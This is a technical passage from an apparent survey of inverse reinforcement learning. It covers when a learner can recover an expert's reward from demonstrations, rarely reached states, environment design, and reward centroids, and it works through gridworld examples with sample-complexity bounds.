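In Four Paths and Double Chain, full AceIRL needed 40% and 51% fewer samples than random exploration. A learner that could sample any state directly needed more than 80% fewer samples than full AceIRL, even with no strategy for choosing among them, so access to states mattered more than the choice of where to explore. In the gridworld, strategic exploration brought no benefit.

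The AceIRL figures for Four Paths and Double Chain come from runs that updated the exploration policy every 50 episodes. When the policy was updated only every 200 episodes, full AceIRL needed 16,160 samples in Four Paths, not much better than random exploration.

In the example with the side room, AceIRL would stop without detecting that anything was missing. Once it has tried the actions in the corridor, its estimated dynamics assign zero probability to reaching cell 7, so the wide interval there does not affect the bound at the starting state. The paper's formal criterion requires small errors in every state, but Metelli and colleagues interpret the guarantee as an average over the states that policies visit, which is the most this stopping rule can ensure.

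### Learning from recordings

A learner that has only recordings can't fill gaps by exploring. Lazzati and colleagues assume two sets of recordings, one of the expert and one of somebody whose actions include all of the expert's and perhaps others. Under their looser definition of the feasible set, the learner doesn't need to know what the expert would do in states the expert never visits. But the learner must still compare the expert's actions with the alternatives, and recordings don't show where an untried action leads.

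They therefore replace the feasible set with two sets that a learner can estimate from recordings:

- the sub-feasible set, which contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every version of the dynamics consistent with the recordings;
- the super-feasible set, which contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under at least one such version.

The true feasible set lies between an inner set and an outer set, and all three are the same if the recordings cover every action in every state. The PIRLO algorithm shrinks the inner set and enlarges the outer one to allow for sampling error, so that the true set still lies between the estimates with high probability.

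Suppose an expert pays a toll of 1 at a gate and collects 10 behind it. Waiting at the gate costs nothing and doesn't open it. If nobody in the recordings waited, the learner can't rule out that the gate opens free for anyone who waits. If it did, paying the toll would be a mistake, so the true reward is not in the sub-feasible set. The super-feasible set contains the true reward along with many wrong ones.

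Lazzati and colleagues prove a general version of this under the heading "A Bitter Lesson". If the only recordings come from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, every reward function in the sub-feasible set assigns that action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in that state. Such a reward function can't represent a sacrifice now for a gain later, and learning it is not much better than copying the expert. A few recordings of people waiting at the gate would solve the problem.

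The learner has to see every situation that occurs in the expert's own runs at least once, so the number of expert recordings it needs depends on how rare the rarest situation is, not on ε. For a 95% chance of including that situation, the learner needs about 300 runs if it occurs in 1% of them, and about 3 million if it occurs once in a million.

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, express coverage as a single number. They pick a policy whose value the learned reward should predict correctly, and compare how often that policy and the recordings visit each state and action. Coverage is good enough if

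(1 / (H|S|)) × Σ d_policy(s, a) / d_recordings(s, a) ≤ C⋆,

where the d's are visiting probabilities and the sum runs over all states, actions and time steps. States that neither visits contribute zero. If the policy visits a state that the recordings never visit, the sum is infinite.

Suppose there are ten states and one time step, and the policy visits each state with probability 0.1. If the recordings also visit the states equally often, C⋆ is 1. If they include the tenth state only once in 10,000 runs and divide the rest evenly, the ratio for that state is 1,000 and C⋆ is about 101. Zhao and colleagues' method needs at most H⁴|S|²C⋆/ε² recorded episodes when ε is small, ignoring logarithms, so this limit is about 100 times higher for the uneven recordings. They also prove a lower bound proportional to C⋆, so even a better method would need more recordings as C⋆ grows.

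Their method subtracts a margin from the estimated reward wherever data are scarce, so that with high probability the estimate never exceeds the true reward. Otherwise a robot might go to a state only because the learner had overestimated the reward there.

If the learner is allowed to explore, Zhao and colleagues have it look for a policy that covers well everything any other policy could visit. The number of actions then replaces C⋆ in the formula. Their measure of error takes the worst case over all policies, but it averages over the states each policy visits, so errors at unreachable states still don't count. They show that this measure is stricter than AceIRL's by constructing pairs of problems whose distance is 0 under AceIRL's measure and 1 under theirs.

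Their theorem for exploring learners applies only when ε is at most H⁻⁹(|S||A|)⁻⁶. For ten states, two actions and ten time steps, that limit is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. So an engineer can't use the theorem to decide how many episodes to plan for, although it does show how the number grows.

### A limit set by the chance of getting there

A theorem about language models gives a simple limit for states that the learner can reach only rarely. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) studies a learner that queries a language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each query starts a new answer, so the learner can't return to an unfinished one and try a different continuation.

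Suppose two models behave identically except after certain unfinished answers, which form a set U. Rege proves that, for any adaptive way of choosing q queries, the transcripts under the two models satisfy

TV ≤ q × P(reach U).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to the same event. P(reach U) is the probability that a single answer passes through U.

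The proof compares the two transcripts round by round. As long as they agree, the learner asks the same next question in both cases. An answer that avoids U has the same probability under both models, so each round adds at most P(reach U) to the probability that the transcripts differ.

Rege's theorem is about language-model generators, but its proof uses little that is specific to them. We can replace unfinished answers with states, and the two models with two rewards under which the expert acts identically outside U (the no-spillover condition), keeping the dynamics the same. The exploring learner, however, chooses its own actions and can head for U, so we let ρ be the highest probability with which any policy reaches U in an episode. The same reasoning then gives TV ≤ Nρ after N episodes. When ρ is zero, the transcripts have the same distribution under both rewards, as in the two-reward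 argument for the side room.

Now suppose that the wall of the side room has a crack, and that even the best attempt gets the robot through it with a probability of only ρ = 1/1,000,000 per episode. As before, either u = 10 and v = 0 or the reverse, with even odds. After N episodes, a learner that has to say which case holds will be right with probability at most 1/2 + Nρ/2. After 1,000 episodes, that is 50.05%. The learner needs at least 333,333 episodes to be right two-thirds of the time, and at least 900,000 to be right 95% of the time.

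These figures are slightly optimistic, because some episodes may reach the room after the learner already has its answer. The probability of reaching the room at least once in N episodes is 1 − (1 − ρ)^N. Even if one answer from the expert is enough, the learner needs about 405,000 episodes to be right two-thirds of the time and 2.3 million to be right 95% of the time.

Rege shows that the limit still holds if each query also returns the model's probabilities for every possible next token at each step. Similarly, an expert who reported the exact probability of each action in every state the robot visited would not help the robot get through the wall any sooner.

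A learner needs far fewer queries if it can return to unfinished answers. In one of Rege's examples, a model is slightly more likely to pick the next token of a hidden sequence than any other token, and it picks at random after any departure from the sequence. Suppose the sequence has 28 tokens, and at each step along it the model chooses between two tokens and picks the right one 60% of the time. A new answer follows the sequence as far as the last token about once in a million tries. A learner that starts every answer from the beginning needs at least 879,000 queries to tell apart, with 95% reliability, two sequences that differ only in that token. If the learner can return to an unfinished answer and extend it by one token, it can find the entire sequence with the same reliability in fewer than 9,000 queries.

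The equivalent for a robot is a simulator that can save the robot's position and restore it later. This helps when a state lies at the end of a long series of unlikely steps, because the robot doesn't have to repeat the earlier ones. It doesn't help the robot get past a solid wall, because the robot never reaches a position on the other side to save.

### When an unreachable state matters

If the robot is deployed in the same environment and starts from the same states, a state that no policy could reach in training stays out of reach, and its reward makes no difference. A rarely reached state is almost as harmless. If the learner spends N episodes trying to reach it and succeeds in each with probability ρ, it still has no answer there with probability (1 − ρ)^N. The deployed robot gets there with probability at most ρ. In the side room a blind guess loses 5 on average, so the expected regret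 from missing answers is at most

5ρ(1 − ρ)^N

per run. For N = 1,000 this never exceeds 0.002, whatever ρ is, because a state that comes up often enough to matter is also likely to turn up in training. Many such states can still add up to a large loss, as they do in the hard tasks of Rajaraman and his co-authors.

This reassurance depends on the state being no easier to reach after deployment. Villin and colleagues count the distribution of starting states as part of the dynamics, so in their terms the dynamics must stay the same. A state may become reachable because runs start somewhere else, or because the same actions lead to new places, for example if the crack in the wall widens or the robot gets a stronger motor.

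After 1,000 training episodes with the cracked wall, the robot is still practically guessing in cell 7. Its average loss per run after deployment is 0.000005 if it reaches that cell once in a million runs, 0.05 if one run in a hundred starts there, and 2.5 if half of them do. The training data are the same in all three cases, so AceIRL's bound is too.

Zhao and colleagues extend their guarantees to a different environment only if it is similar enough to the original, by a measure modelled on their coverage condition. This requirement can be demanding. If half of the deployed runs start in cell 7 and the robot reached that cell once in a million training episodes, the ratio in the coverage condition is 500,000 for that cell. If a solid wall blocks the cell during training, the ratio is infinite, and more training in the same building won't help unless the robot is given a way in.

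## Choosing the environment in which the expert demonstrates

A learner that is allowed to change the environment can add an entrance to the side room. Suppose it adds a door from cell 3 to cell 7, that stepping through the door gives a reward of −1 like any other step, and that the true values are u = 3 and v = 0. The expert still walks left from cell 3, because going left is worth 8 and using the door is worth only −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7. The learner can infer that neither u nor v exceeds 10, but not which is larger. If the learner also blocks both ends of the corridor, the expert must either walk back and forth forever, for a total discounted reward of −10, or use the door. The expert goes through the door and then steps left, which makes cell 7 a training state.

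Changing the environment can also let the learner distinguish between rewards that produce the same behaviour everywhere in the original building, which no choice of state in that building can do.

### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

Amin, Jiang and Singh, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), consider a person who has the same private reward θ⋆ across a series of tasks. Each task adds a known reward R, and the person acts optimally for the sum θ⋆ + R. In their driving example, R rewards the car for completing a parallel parking manoeuvre, while θ⋆ covers things that are hard to write down, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars. Both rewards are functions of the state, and θ⋆ is between −1 and 1 in every state.

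If the learner may choose both the environment and R, the reward added to the person's own reward θ⋆, it can use the same simple environment for every task. In every state, one action keeps the person there forever and the other moves them permanently to a reference state with zero reward. The person stays in state s if θ⋆(s) + R(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative, so the learner finds out from each task whether θ⋆(s) is above or below −R(s). For example, if θ⋆(s) is 0.3, the person stays when R(s) is −0.2 and leaves when R(s) is −0.4.

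1. With R(s) = 0 the person stays, so θ⋆(s) is at least 0.
2. With R(s) = −0.5 the person leaves, so θ⋆(s) is at most 0.5.
3. With R(s) = −0.25 the person stays, so θ⋆(s) is at least 0.25.
4. With R(s) = −0.375 the person leaves, so θ⋆(s) is at most 0.375.

The learner runs this search in all states at once. After T tasks its error is at most 2⁻ᵀ in every state, so seven tasks bring it below 0.01, whether there are ten states or a million. So few tasks are enough partly because runs can start in any state except the reference state, and the learner sees the person's complete behaviour. Each task therefore supplies an answer for every state other than the reference state, which comes to about seven million answers from seven tasks when there are a million states.

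Amin and colleagues also prove that two rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by the same constant in every state. Shaping that changes rewards by different amounts in different states therefore changes the optimal behaviour in some task. The constant can't be detected in any task, but it doesn't affect which behaviour is optimal.

To do this, the learner must control the environment as well as R. Amin and colleagues study a middle case in which the environment stays fixed and the learner sets R as it likes. They describe each policy by how often it visits each state, and show that if all policies have the same total along some direction of the reward, the learner may never recover θ⋆ along that direction. No policy in the corridor ever visits cell 7, so the total for that cell is always zero. Whatever reward the learner offered the expert in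 the corridor or the side room, it would learn nothing about u and v.

### When somebody else picks the tasks

In the other half of the paper, the tasks arrive in an order that an adversary may have chosen. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the policy is worse than the best one by more than ε, the person counts a mistake and demonstrates the right behaviour. The aim is to make few mistakes in total, however many tasks arrive.

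The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, of rewards that could still be θ⋆, and acts on the reward at its centre. When that leads to a mistake, the demonstration shows that θ⋆ lies on one side of a plane through the centre. The algorithm discards the other half and draws a new ellipsoid around what is left, which always has a smaller volume. The rewards within ε/2 of θ⋆ survive every cut, so the volume cannot shrink for ever, and the number of mistakes is at most

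2d(d + 1) × log(4√d / ε),

where d is the number of unknown reward values. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1 this comes to about 1,065. Amin and colleagues also show that no algorithm can avoid a number of mistakes proportional to d × log(1/ε). Their adversary goes through the d values again and again, each time asking a question that the agent has about an even chance of getting wrong.

This guarantee doesn't require the agent to identify the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the agent can copy the first demonstration and never learn anything else. The bound limits how often the agent makes mistakes, but not when it makes them. For the side room, this means that the first task that starts in cell 7 can go wrong even after a million tasks in the corridor, so a person has to be watching to correct it.

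In a version where the person shows single trajectories, Amin and colleagues have the person start the correction in the state where the agent erred. Someone who started the task from the beginning might never reach that state, and the demonstration would then be irrelevant to the mistake.

### Why a second environment can expose shaping

An expert's noisy behaviour can reveal shaping without any task rewards. In the earlier example, the shaped reward gives the expert an extra 4.5 for stepping left from cell 3 and subtracts it on the next step.

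Suppose the learner changes the building so that any step from cell 3 ends the run, while the reward for each step stays the same. The expert then keeps the extra reward that shaping adds for going left, because the run ends before later steps can subtract it. Under the original reward, left and right both give −1, and a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 goes left half the time. Under the shaped reward, left gives 3.5, and the expert goes left 99% of the time.

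Not every change would have worked. If the learner had only bricked up the exit at cell 5, the expert would still repay the 4.5 on entering and leaving cell 2, and the two rewards would still look alike. A change to the reward escapes notice in both environments only if it is a shaping term in both, that is, if there are potentials Φ and Φ′ with

γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) = γ E′[Φ′(s′)] − Φ′(s) for every state s and action a,

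where E and E′ average over the next state under the two dynamics. Adding a constant to all rewards always satisfies this when runs never end. If the dynamics differ enough, nothing else does. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 100 unknown rewards. One environment in which the expert can reach every state pins down 80 combinations of them and leaves one free number per state, and a suitable second environment brings the total to 99.

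Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, were among the first to prove results of this kind. Villin and colleagues point out that this line of work assumes the learner knows the expert's policy and the dynamics give good coverage of the states. It therefore addresses shaping but not states that nobody reaches. If two buildings both have a solid wall around the side room, demonstrations in them give the learner no information about cell 7, however much their corridors differ.

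These results also don't show which environments the learner should pick. Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment design for inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed picking the environment where the current reward estimate is likely to do worst. In their experiments, this produced rewards that transferred better, from fewer demonstrations, than picking environments at random. They gave no guarantee on the number of demonstrations, and their rule requires a lot of computation. By the hundredth round, a single choice among 100 environments requires solving on the order of 10,000 planning problems.

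### Curvature as information

Villin and colleagues give a rule that takes less computation, and a guarantee, for the setting described earlier, with weighted features and a fixed set of dynamics to choose from. Their expert is Boltzmann-rational in a slightly different sense from before, in that it maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The learner knows the size of that bonus.

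The method rests on the curvature of the best achievable value, including the bonus, as a function of the reward. Take a run that starts in cell 7 and ends after one step. The best value is

V = (1/β) × log(exp(βu) + exp(βv)),

and its second derivative with respect to u is β p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the expert steps left. If β = 1 and u equals v, the curvature is 0.25, and a small change in u visibly shifts the expert's choices. If u exceeds v by 10, it is about 0.00005, because the expert almost always steps left and a slightly different u would hardly change that. If u and v rise together, p stays the same and the curvature in that direction is zero.

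Curvature measures both how much the expert's behaviour reveals about the reward and how differently from the expert a learner with the wrong reward would behave. Where it is zero, the learner can't find out the reward under those dynamics, but it also performs no worse under them for not knowing it. Villin and colleagues show that the directions with zero curvature are the same whatever the true reward is, so the learner can work them out before the expert demonstrates anything.

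Each item on the menu thus has an identifiable subspace, which consists of the directions in which the reward affects behaviour. The joint identifiable subspace combines those of all the items. Three versions of the building illustrate this for u and v.

- In the original building, where every run starts in the corridor, neither u nor v affects behaviour.
- If runs start in cell 7, the difference u − v affects behaviour but the sum u + v does not.
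- If there is a door from cell 3, both matter, because the expert has to decide whether the room is worth entering as well as which way to step inside it.

A menu with only the original building and the start in cell 7 therefore covers u − v but not u + v. With the door added, the menu covers both.

### The two-phase algorithm

The learner has n rounds and sees m demonstrations in each.

1. In the warm-up phase, it goes through the menu in turn, because it doesn't yet know enough about the reward to calculate curvatures reliably.
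2. It estimates the reward by finding weights whose best policies collect the same features, on average, as the expert did.
3. For each item on the menu, it calculates the information gain. This is the largest ratio, over all directions in the joint subspace, between the curvature that the item offers and the curvature that the learner has already accumulated.
4. It asks for demonstrations under the item with the largest gain, updates its estimate, and goes back to step 3.

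Suppose that 99 of the 100 items on a menu reveal the same direction and the other item reveals a different one. Each demonstration adds 0.25 units of information about the direction it reveals. After one pass through the menu, the learner has 24.75 units about the common direction and 0.25 about the rare one. Repeating a common item would then have a gain of about 0.01, while repeating the rare item would have a gain of 1. The learner therefore chooses the rare item for the next 98 rounds, until it has equal information about both directions. After 200 rounds it has 25 units about each. A learner that kept cycling through the menu would have only 0.5 units about the rare direction by then, a fiftieth as much.

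The theory gives the same factor. For items on the menu, only the term d⋆ d_U / (nm) of the earlier bound remains, where d_U is the dimension of the joint subspace. The bound for cycling through the menu has the number of items in place of d_U, which in the example is 100 instead of 2.

Regret falls as 1/n, faster than the error in the reward, which falls as 1/√n. This is because a small error in the reward changes the best policy only slightly, and near an optimum, regret grows with the square of that change. Halving the error in the reward therefore cuts the regret to a quarter.

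The warm-up is the weak point because the theorem's condition for ending it would take more than ten million rounds to satisfy with the settings used in the accompanying experiments, where runs last 100 steps, β is 20 and the learner sees one demonstration per round. Villin and colleagues call the condition conservative and instead use a third of the rounds, about 33 out of 100, for the warm-up.

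They also give a version that picks the whole sequence of environments before the first demonstration, by calculating every curvature as if all rewards were zero. Its bound doesn't grow with the size of the menu either, although the constants are far larger. The benefit may therefore come more from choosing environments that differ from one another than from adapting to the expert's demonstrations.

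### Mazes and random problems

One set of experiments used menus of 100 mazes with 49 cells each. Walls were placed at random, and three goal cells had unknown rewards between 0 and 1. After 20 demonstrations, the active rule without a warm-up had the same worst-case regret across the menu as the round-robin learner had after 100. The two-phase version lagged behind and caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

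The active learner often asked for demonstrations in unsolvable mazes. When every goal was walled off and the rest of the maze was open, the expert wandered at random, which showed that no reachable cell was worth more than any other. An optimal expert who broke ties in a fixed way would not have revealed this.

The other set used random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and a menu of 10 dynamics. Where all 10 revealed the same information, the choice between them made no difference. Villin and colleagues also used more varied menus. The dynamics in a uniformly diverse menu all differ from one another to a similar degree, while an arbitrarily diverse menu has some that are very similar and others that are unlike the rest. After 100 demonstrations, they tested the learned rewards on 1,000 dynamics that were not on the menu. The table gives the worst regret over these, multiplied by 100.

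| Method | Uniformly diverse menu | Arbitrarily diverse menu |
|---|---|---|
| Active, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active, two phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (2024) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

On the uniformly diverse menus, the active rule without warm-up chose the items about equally often, as round-robin does, and had 9% less regret than round-robin. On the arbitrarily diverse menus, it had 36% less. The theorem doesn't explain this advantage, because its bound is better than the one for round-robin only if the menu has more items than d_U. The menus here have 10 items, and d_U should be at least 80 if the expert can reach every state.

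The set of available environments seems to have mattered more than the rule for choosing among them. Round-robin selection from a uniformly diverse set did about four times as well as the best active method did on an arbitrarily diverse set. With only one environment, inferring a reward transferred worse than copying the expert's policy, even though transfer is the usual reason to infer a reward.

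These dynamics were new to the learner, but the states probably weren't, because a random problem with 20 states rarely has one that no policy can reach. So the test is mostly about reward shaping and similar ambiguities. It doesn't show how well a learned reward would work in states the expert could never reach.

### What the menu leaves out

For dynamics that are not on the menu, the bound on regret has the additional term described earlier, which more demonstrations do not reduce. The term arises because the demonstrations can leave some rewards undetermined. In the side room example, suppose the menu consists of the original building and the start in cell 7, and after many demonstrations the learner has determined that u − v = 3. Then u = 3 and v = 0 fit the demonstrations, and so do u = 13 and v = 10.

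If deployed runs start in cell 7, the robot steps left and loses nothing. But if a door is added to cell 3, the robot must decide whether to go through it. Walking left is worth 8 in either case, while the door is worth 1.7 under the lower pair of rewards and 10.7 under the higher pair. Wrongly taking the door loses 6.3, and wrongly walking left loses 2.7. The robot can't tell which pair is correct, however many times it has seen the expert act in cell 7.

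Lasting regret can thus come from seen states as well as unseen ones. The expert's policy in a state can show what to do there without showing how much the state is worth, and the right action in a new environment may depend on that worth. The access condition therefore has to refer to environments as well as states. The floor then depends on everything the expert's policies across the menu would reveal.

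Villin and colleagues point out that only a different set of environments to choose from can reduce the lasting regret. In practice, someone has to think of the right environments and be able to build them. A laboratory that can change an object's friction can't easily stage a flood or a crash with real casualties, and a simulator only shows how a person acts in a simulated one.

The learner can find out in advance whether a target environment is covered, but only if it knows the target's dynamics and the features. These are enough to compute which directions of the reward matter in the target, and the learner can then check whether those directions lie inside the joint subspace.

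### When the environment is another player

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a learner that changes the expert's situation by changing its own behaviour. The learner is a leader, such as a team of park rangers, that commits to a policy. The expert is a follower, such as a poacher, who observes the policy and responds. The leader wants to infer the follower's reward to pick a better policy.

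They prove that if the leader sticks to one policy, even unlimited observations may not be enough. In a version of their example, the rangers spend a share q of their days in the north of the park and want poachers to go south. The poachers' preference for the south is q − 0.5 in one possible world and 0.5 − q in the other. If the rangers always use q = 0.5, poachers with β = 1 split evenly in both worlds, so observing them doesn't reveal which world is the real one. The best policy is q = 1 in the first world and q = 0 in the second, and it sends 62% of poachers south in each. Whatever policy the rangers finally choose, the share of poachers who go south will be at least 12 percentage points below this in one of the worlds.

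If the rangers try q = 1 for a while, 62% of poachers go south in one world and 38% in the other. About 43 observations are then enough to tell which world it is with 95% confidence, so varying the policy removes the floor in this example.

Bergerault and colleagues then ask how quickly an adaptive leader can learn. They construct a game with d ≥ 32 features in which, after K ≥ 4d observations, every learner has an expected regret of at least

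(R_max / 44) × √(d/K)

for some follower, where R_max is the leader's largest possible reward. Their own algorithm, which selects policies by a curvature measure much like that of Villin and colleagues, matches the dependence on K up to logarithms. To cut the regret to a tenth, the leader needs 100 times as many observations. Under the 1/n rate of Villin and colleagues, 10 times as many would do. The difference seems to come from the bonus for unpredictability, which Villin and colleagues also count when they measure regret and which makes small errors cheap. A leader that has to decide between nearly equal options gets no such allowance.

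This lower bound tends to zero as K grows, so it describes slow learning rather than a floor. The leader can avoid a floor because it may try every policy in training that it could use later. If some part of the follower's reward never affects the response to any of those policies, the leader doesn't need to know it. A robot in a new building may need to know parts of the reward that had no effect on the behavior it saw in training. Bergerault and colleagues treat only games in which each side moves once. They leave open how a leader should explore in games with states, where the question of reaching a state would arise again.

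### When the expert's rationality is unknown

All these results assume that the learner knows how the expert turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without this knowledge, even the expert's behaviour in every possible situation does not determine the reward.

They split an agent into a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The learner observes the policy and has to infer the reward from it, but many pairs of planner and reward give the same policy. Three of these pairs need no special construction.

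- A perfectly rational planner, with a reward that pays for doing whatever the agent in fact does.
- A perfectly anti-rational planner, which always takes the worst action, with the same reward multiplied by −1.
- A planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed policy anyway, with any reward at all.

The corridor shows why new environments don't help. An expert who maximises r walks left from cell 3, and so does one who minimises −r. If the learner adds doors, moves walls or changes where the steps lead, the two experts still behave identically, because minimising −r is the same as maximising r. Every transcript has the same probability with either expert, so the two-reward argument applies to a menu of all possible environments. A robot that mistakenly maximised −r would gain 1 for each ordinary step and lose by taking either exit, so it would pace up and down for ever. Under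 the true reward, this is worth −10, compared with 8 for walking left.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations doesn't exclude such pairs, because the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be. The anti-rational pair, for example, differs from the rational one only by two minus signs. An accurate account of a real person would probably be more complicated than any of the three, because it would have to include the biases that separate what the person wants from what the person does.

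The usual reply is to add assumptions about the expert's rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that some are necessary, but argue that they cannot be inferred from observed behaviour alone. Amin and colleagues assume an optimal expert, and Villin and colleagues assume a Boltzmann-rational one with a known β. Either assumption rules out the anti-rational expert.

Villin and colleagues bound how much wrong assumptions about the expert increase the learner's regret, but their proof covers only tiny errors. The expert may act on a slightly different reward from the true one, or have a β that differs from the value the learner assumes. The learner's regret then rises by an amount proportional to the expert's own regret, and more demonstrations do not remove this increase. For a wrong β, the bound on the increase grows with the square of the relative error. With the settings of their experiments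 and reward weights of length one, the assumed β has to be within about 0.0005% of the true one for the proof to apply.

A learner could also try to measure the expert's rationality by adding known task rewards, as in repeated inverse reinforcement learning. If it adds a reward of 1 for stepping left where the two directions are otherwise equal, an expert with β = 1 goes left 73% of the time, one with β = 3 goes left 95% of the time, and an anti-rational expert goes right. This works if the expert values the added reward as the learner expects and is as rational in choices without an added reward as in choices with one. People who are careful with money may still be careless about their health, and the learner again needs an assumption to distinguish that carelessness from indifference to health.

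## Filling the gap with assumptions, or acting cautiously

Sometimes nobody can ask the expert about the state that matters, add a door to it, or build a convincing simulation of it. A robot that starts in cell 7 must still step left or right. Its designer can either assume how the unseen reward relates to rewards the expert has revealed, or make the robot avoid anything it has no evidence about.

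### Features that link one state to another

The most common assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The no-link condition then fails, because the same weights apply in every state.

Suppose every step that ends a run has two features, the number of parcels it delivers and the number of neighbours it disturbs, and that its reward is w₁ × parcels + w₂ × neighbours. In each of two open rooms, a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 chooses between a door and an exit that has zero reward.

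- In one room, the door delivers a parcel and disturbs nobody. The expert takes it 88% of the time, so w₁ = 2.
- In the other, the door delivers nothing and disturbs one neighbour. The expert takes it 27% of the time, so w₂ = −1.

In cell 7, stepping left delivers three parcels and disturbs one neighbour, while stepping right delivers one parcel and disturbs nobody. So u = 3 × 2 − 1 = 5 for left and v = 2 for right. The robot should therefore step left, even though nobody has seen the expert in that cell.

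This works because the two steps from cell 7 differ by two parcels and one neighbour, and the expert has revealed what each is worth. Choosing questions well matters again, because a learner that uses all its questions in the parcel room learns w₁ very precisely but can't tell how bad it is to disturb a neighbour.

Suppose that stepping left also means crossing a wet floor, and that no open room has one. Then u = 5 + w₃, and the robot should step left only if w₃ is above −3. No answer from the open rooms depends on w₃. This would still be true if every option in those rooms involved crossing the same wet floor, because w₃ would add equally to the value of each option and cancel out.

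Features that always change together cause a similar problem. If every delivery in training disturbed exactly one neighbour, the expert would reveal only that w₁ + w₂ = 1. The difference u − v is 2w₁ + w₂, which is 3 if the weights are 2 and −1, but −2 if they are −3 and 4.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this kind of reasoning into a test on a matrix's rank, which is the number of independent directions that the data cover. They extend the test to rewards that are linear in given features. They also give conditions under which the data are enough to train an optimal agent in a new environment even though the reward remains ambiguous. In the example, that happens if the wet floor lies under both steps from cell 7, because the robot then doesn't need to know w₃.

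The assumption can also be false without anyone noticing. If the customer wants only one parcel, the second and third are worth nothing, so u is 1 and the robot should step right. The open rooms never offered more than one parcel, so the expert's answers there fit the assumption and this alternative equally well. Less rigid models reduce this risk but don't remove it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a method based on Gaussian processes, which in effect assume that states with similar features have similar rewards. The method can predict the reward at an unseen state, but only within the range of features the model covers.

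How restrictive it is to assume a linear reward depends on the features. In the experiments of Villin and colleagues, each state-action pair had its own feature. Any reward is linear in such features, so the assumption did not link the rewards of different pairs, and an answer in one state could not reveal the weights that applied in another.

### Planning with the average reward

No feature in the example describes the wet floor, so the designer needs some other way to choose. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider a learner that has demonstrations from one environment, must act in another, and cannot get more information. Many existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and plan for it, which works well only if the guess is lucky. Lazzati and Metelli instead look for the policy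 with the lowest average regret over the feasible set.

This is easier than it sounds. A policy's value is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy collects it, so its average value over many reward functions equals its value under their mean, r̄. Therefore

average regret of π = average of V⋆(r) − V^π(r̄),

where V⋆(r) is the best achievable value under r. Only the last term depends on π, so the learner just has to find the best policy for r̄. This mean reward is the centroid of the set.

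The mean depends on how much weight each reward gets. Since the feasible set is unbounded, no average can give every reward in it equal weight. Ramachandran and Amir proposed equal weights for all reward functions with values between −1 and 1, but this favours some policies over others. Lazzati and Metelli show this with two states and two actions. In state 1 the agent can stay or move to state 2, and in state 2 both actions keep it there. There are four deterministic policies, so neutral weights would make each of them optimal a quarter of the time. But with Ramachandran and Amir's weights and a discount factor close to 1, each policy that stays in state 1 is optimal only a sixth of the time, because state 2 has two actions that could earn a high reward forever and state 1 has only one.

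They therefore give equal weight to all rewards for which the optimal values, and the losses from single wrong actions, stay within certain limits. These limits make every deterministic policy equally likely to be optimal in the training environment. For an optimal expert, the centroid then has a simple form, up to rescaling:

- 1 for the action the expert takes in a state it visits;
- 0 for any other action in such a state;
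- 1/|A| for every action in a state the expert never visits, where |A| is the number of actions.

In cell 7, both steps therefore have a reward of 1/2. Each could be the right one, worth 1, or the wrong one, worth 0, and the formula averages these values. This gives the robot no reason to prefer either step. More demonstrations in the corridor would not change the 1/2, because they only help the learner find every state that the expert visits.

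Planning for the centroid is safe in the original environment, where Lazzati and Metelli prove that the resulting policy is also optimal under the expert's true reward. To test the centroid in a new environment, they simulated an expert that walked right for a few steps on a ten-by-ten grid and then stopped, and they reversed the direction of every arrow action in the new environment. The centroid policy largely replayed the expert's actions in the cells the expert had visited, and it closely resembled a policy built to match how often the expert took each action in each cell. The simulations compared only behaviour, so they don't show how much the policy would have earned under the expert's true reward.

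Replaying the expert's actions may not achieve what the expert wanted. Suppose the expert walks three steps right and then stays put, and the robot starts in the same cell with its direction controls reversed. Choosing "right" there earns 1 but moves the robot left, into a cell the expert never visited, where any of the five actions earns 1/5. With a discount factor of 0.7, moving back and forth between these two cells is worth 2.2, while going to the expert's stopping place and staying there is worth only 1.1. With a discount factor of 0.95, the values are 12.2 and 17.1. If the expert wanted to reach the stopping place, the robot with the lower discount factor never gets there.

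For a Boltzmann-rational expert, the centroid is log(π(a | s) / π_max(s)), where π_max(s) is the probability of the expert's most frequent action in s. In cell 3 of the corridor, this gives 0 for left and −2.7 for right, which matches the true difference between 8 and 5.3. The result assumes that the expert can visit every state. If the recordings miss a state, the algorithm fills in the lowest reward it allows, rather than the intermediate value 1/|A| it uses for an optimal expert. A robot may therefore avoid a state or be drawn to it because of a filler value.

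Lazzati and Metelli say they use their distribution as a mathematical tool and do not assume that the expert's reward came from it. They also note that the distribution may not treat all policies equally in a new environment, which is where the learner needs it. The method is a reasonable way to choose an answer when nothing better is available, but it doesn't reveal what the expert wants.

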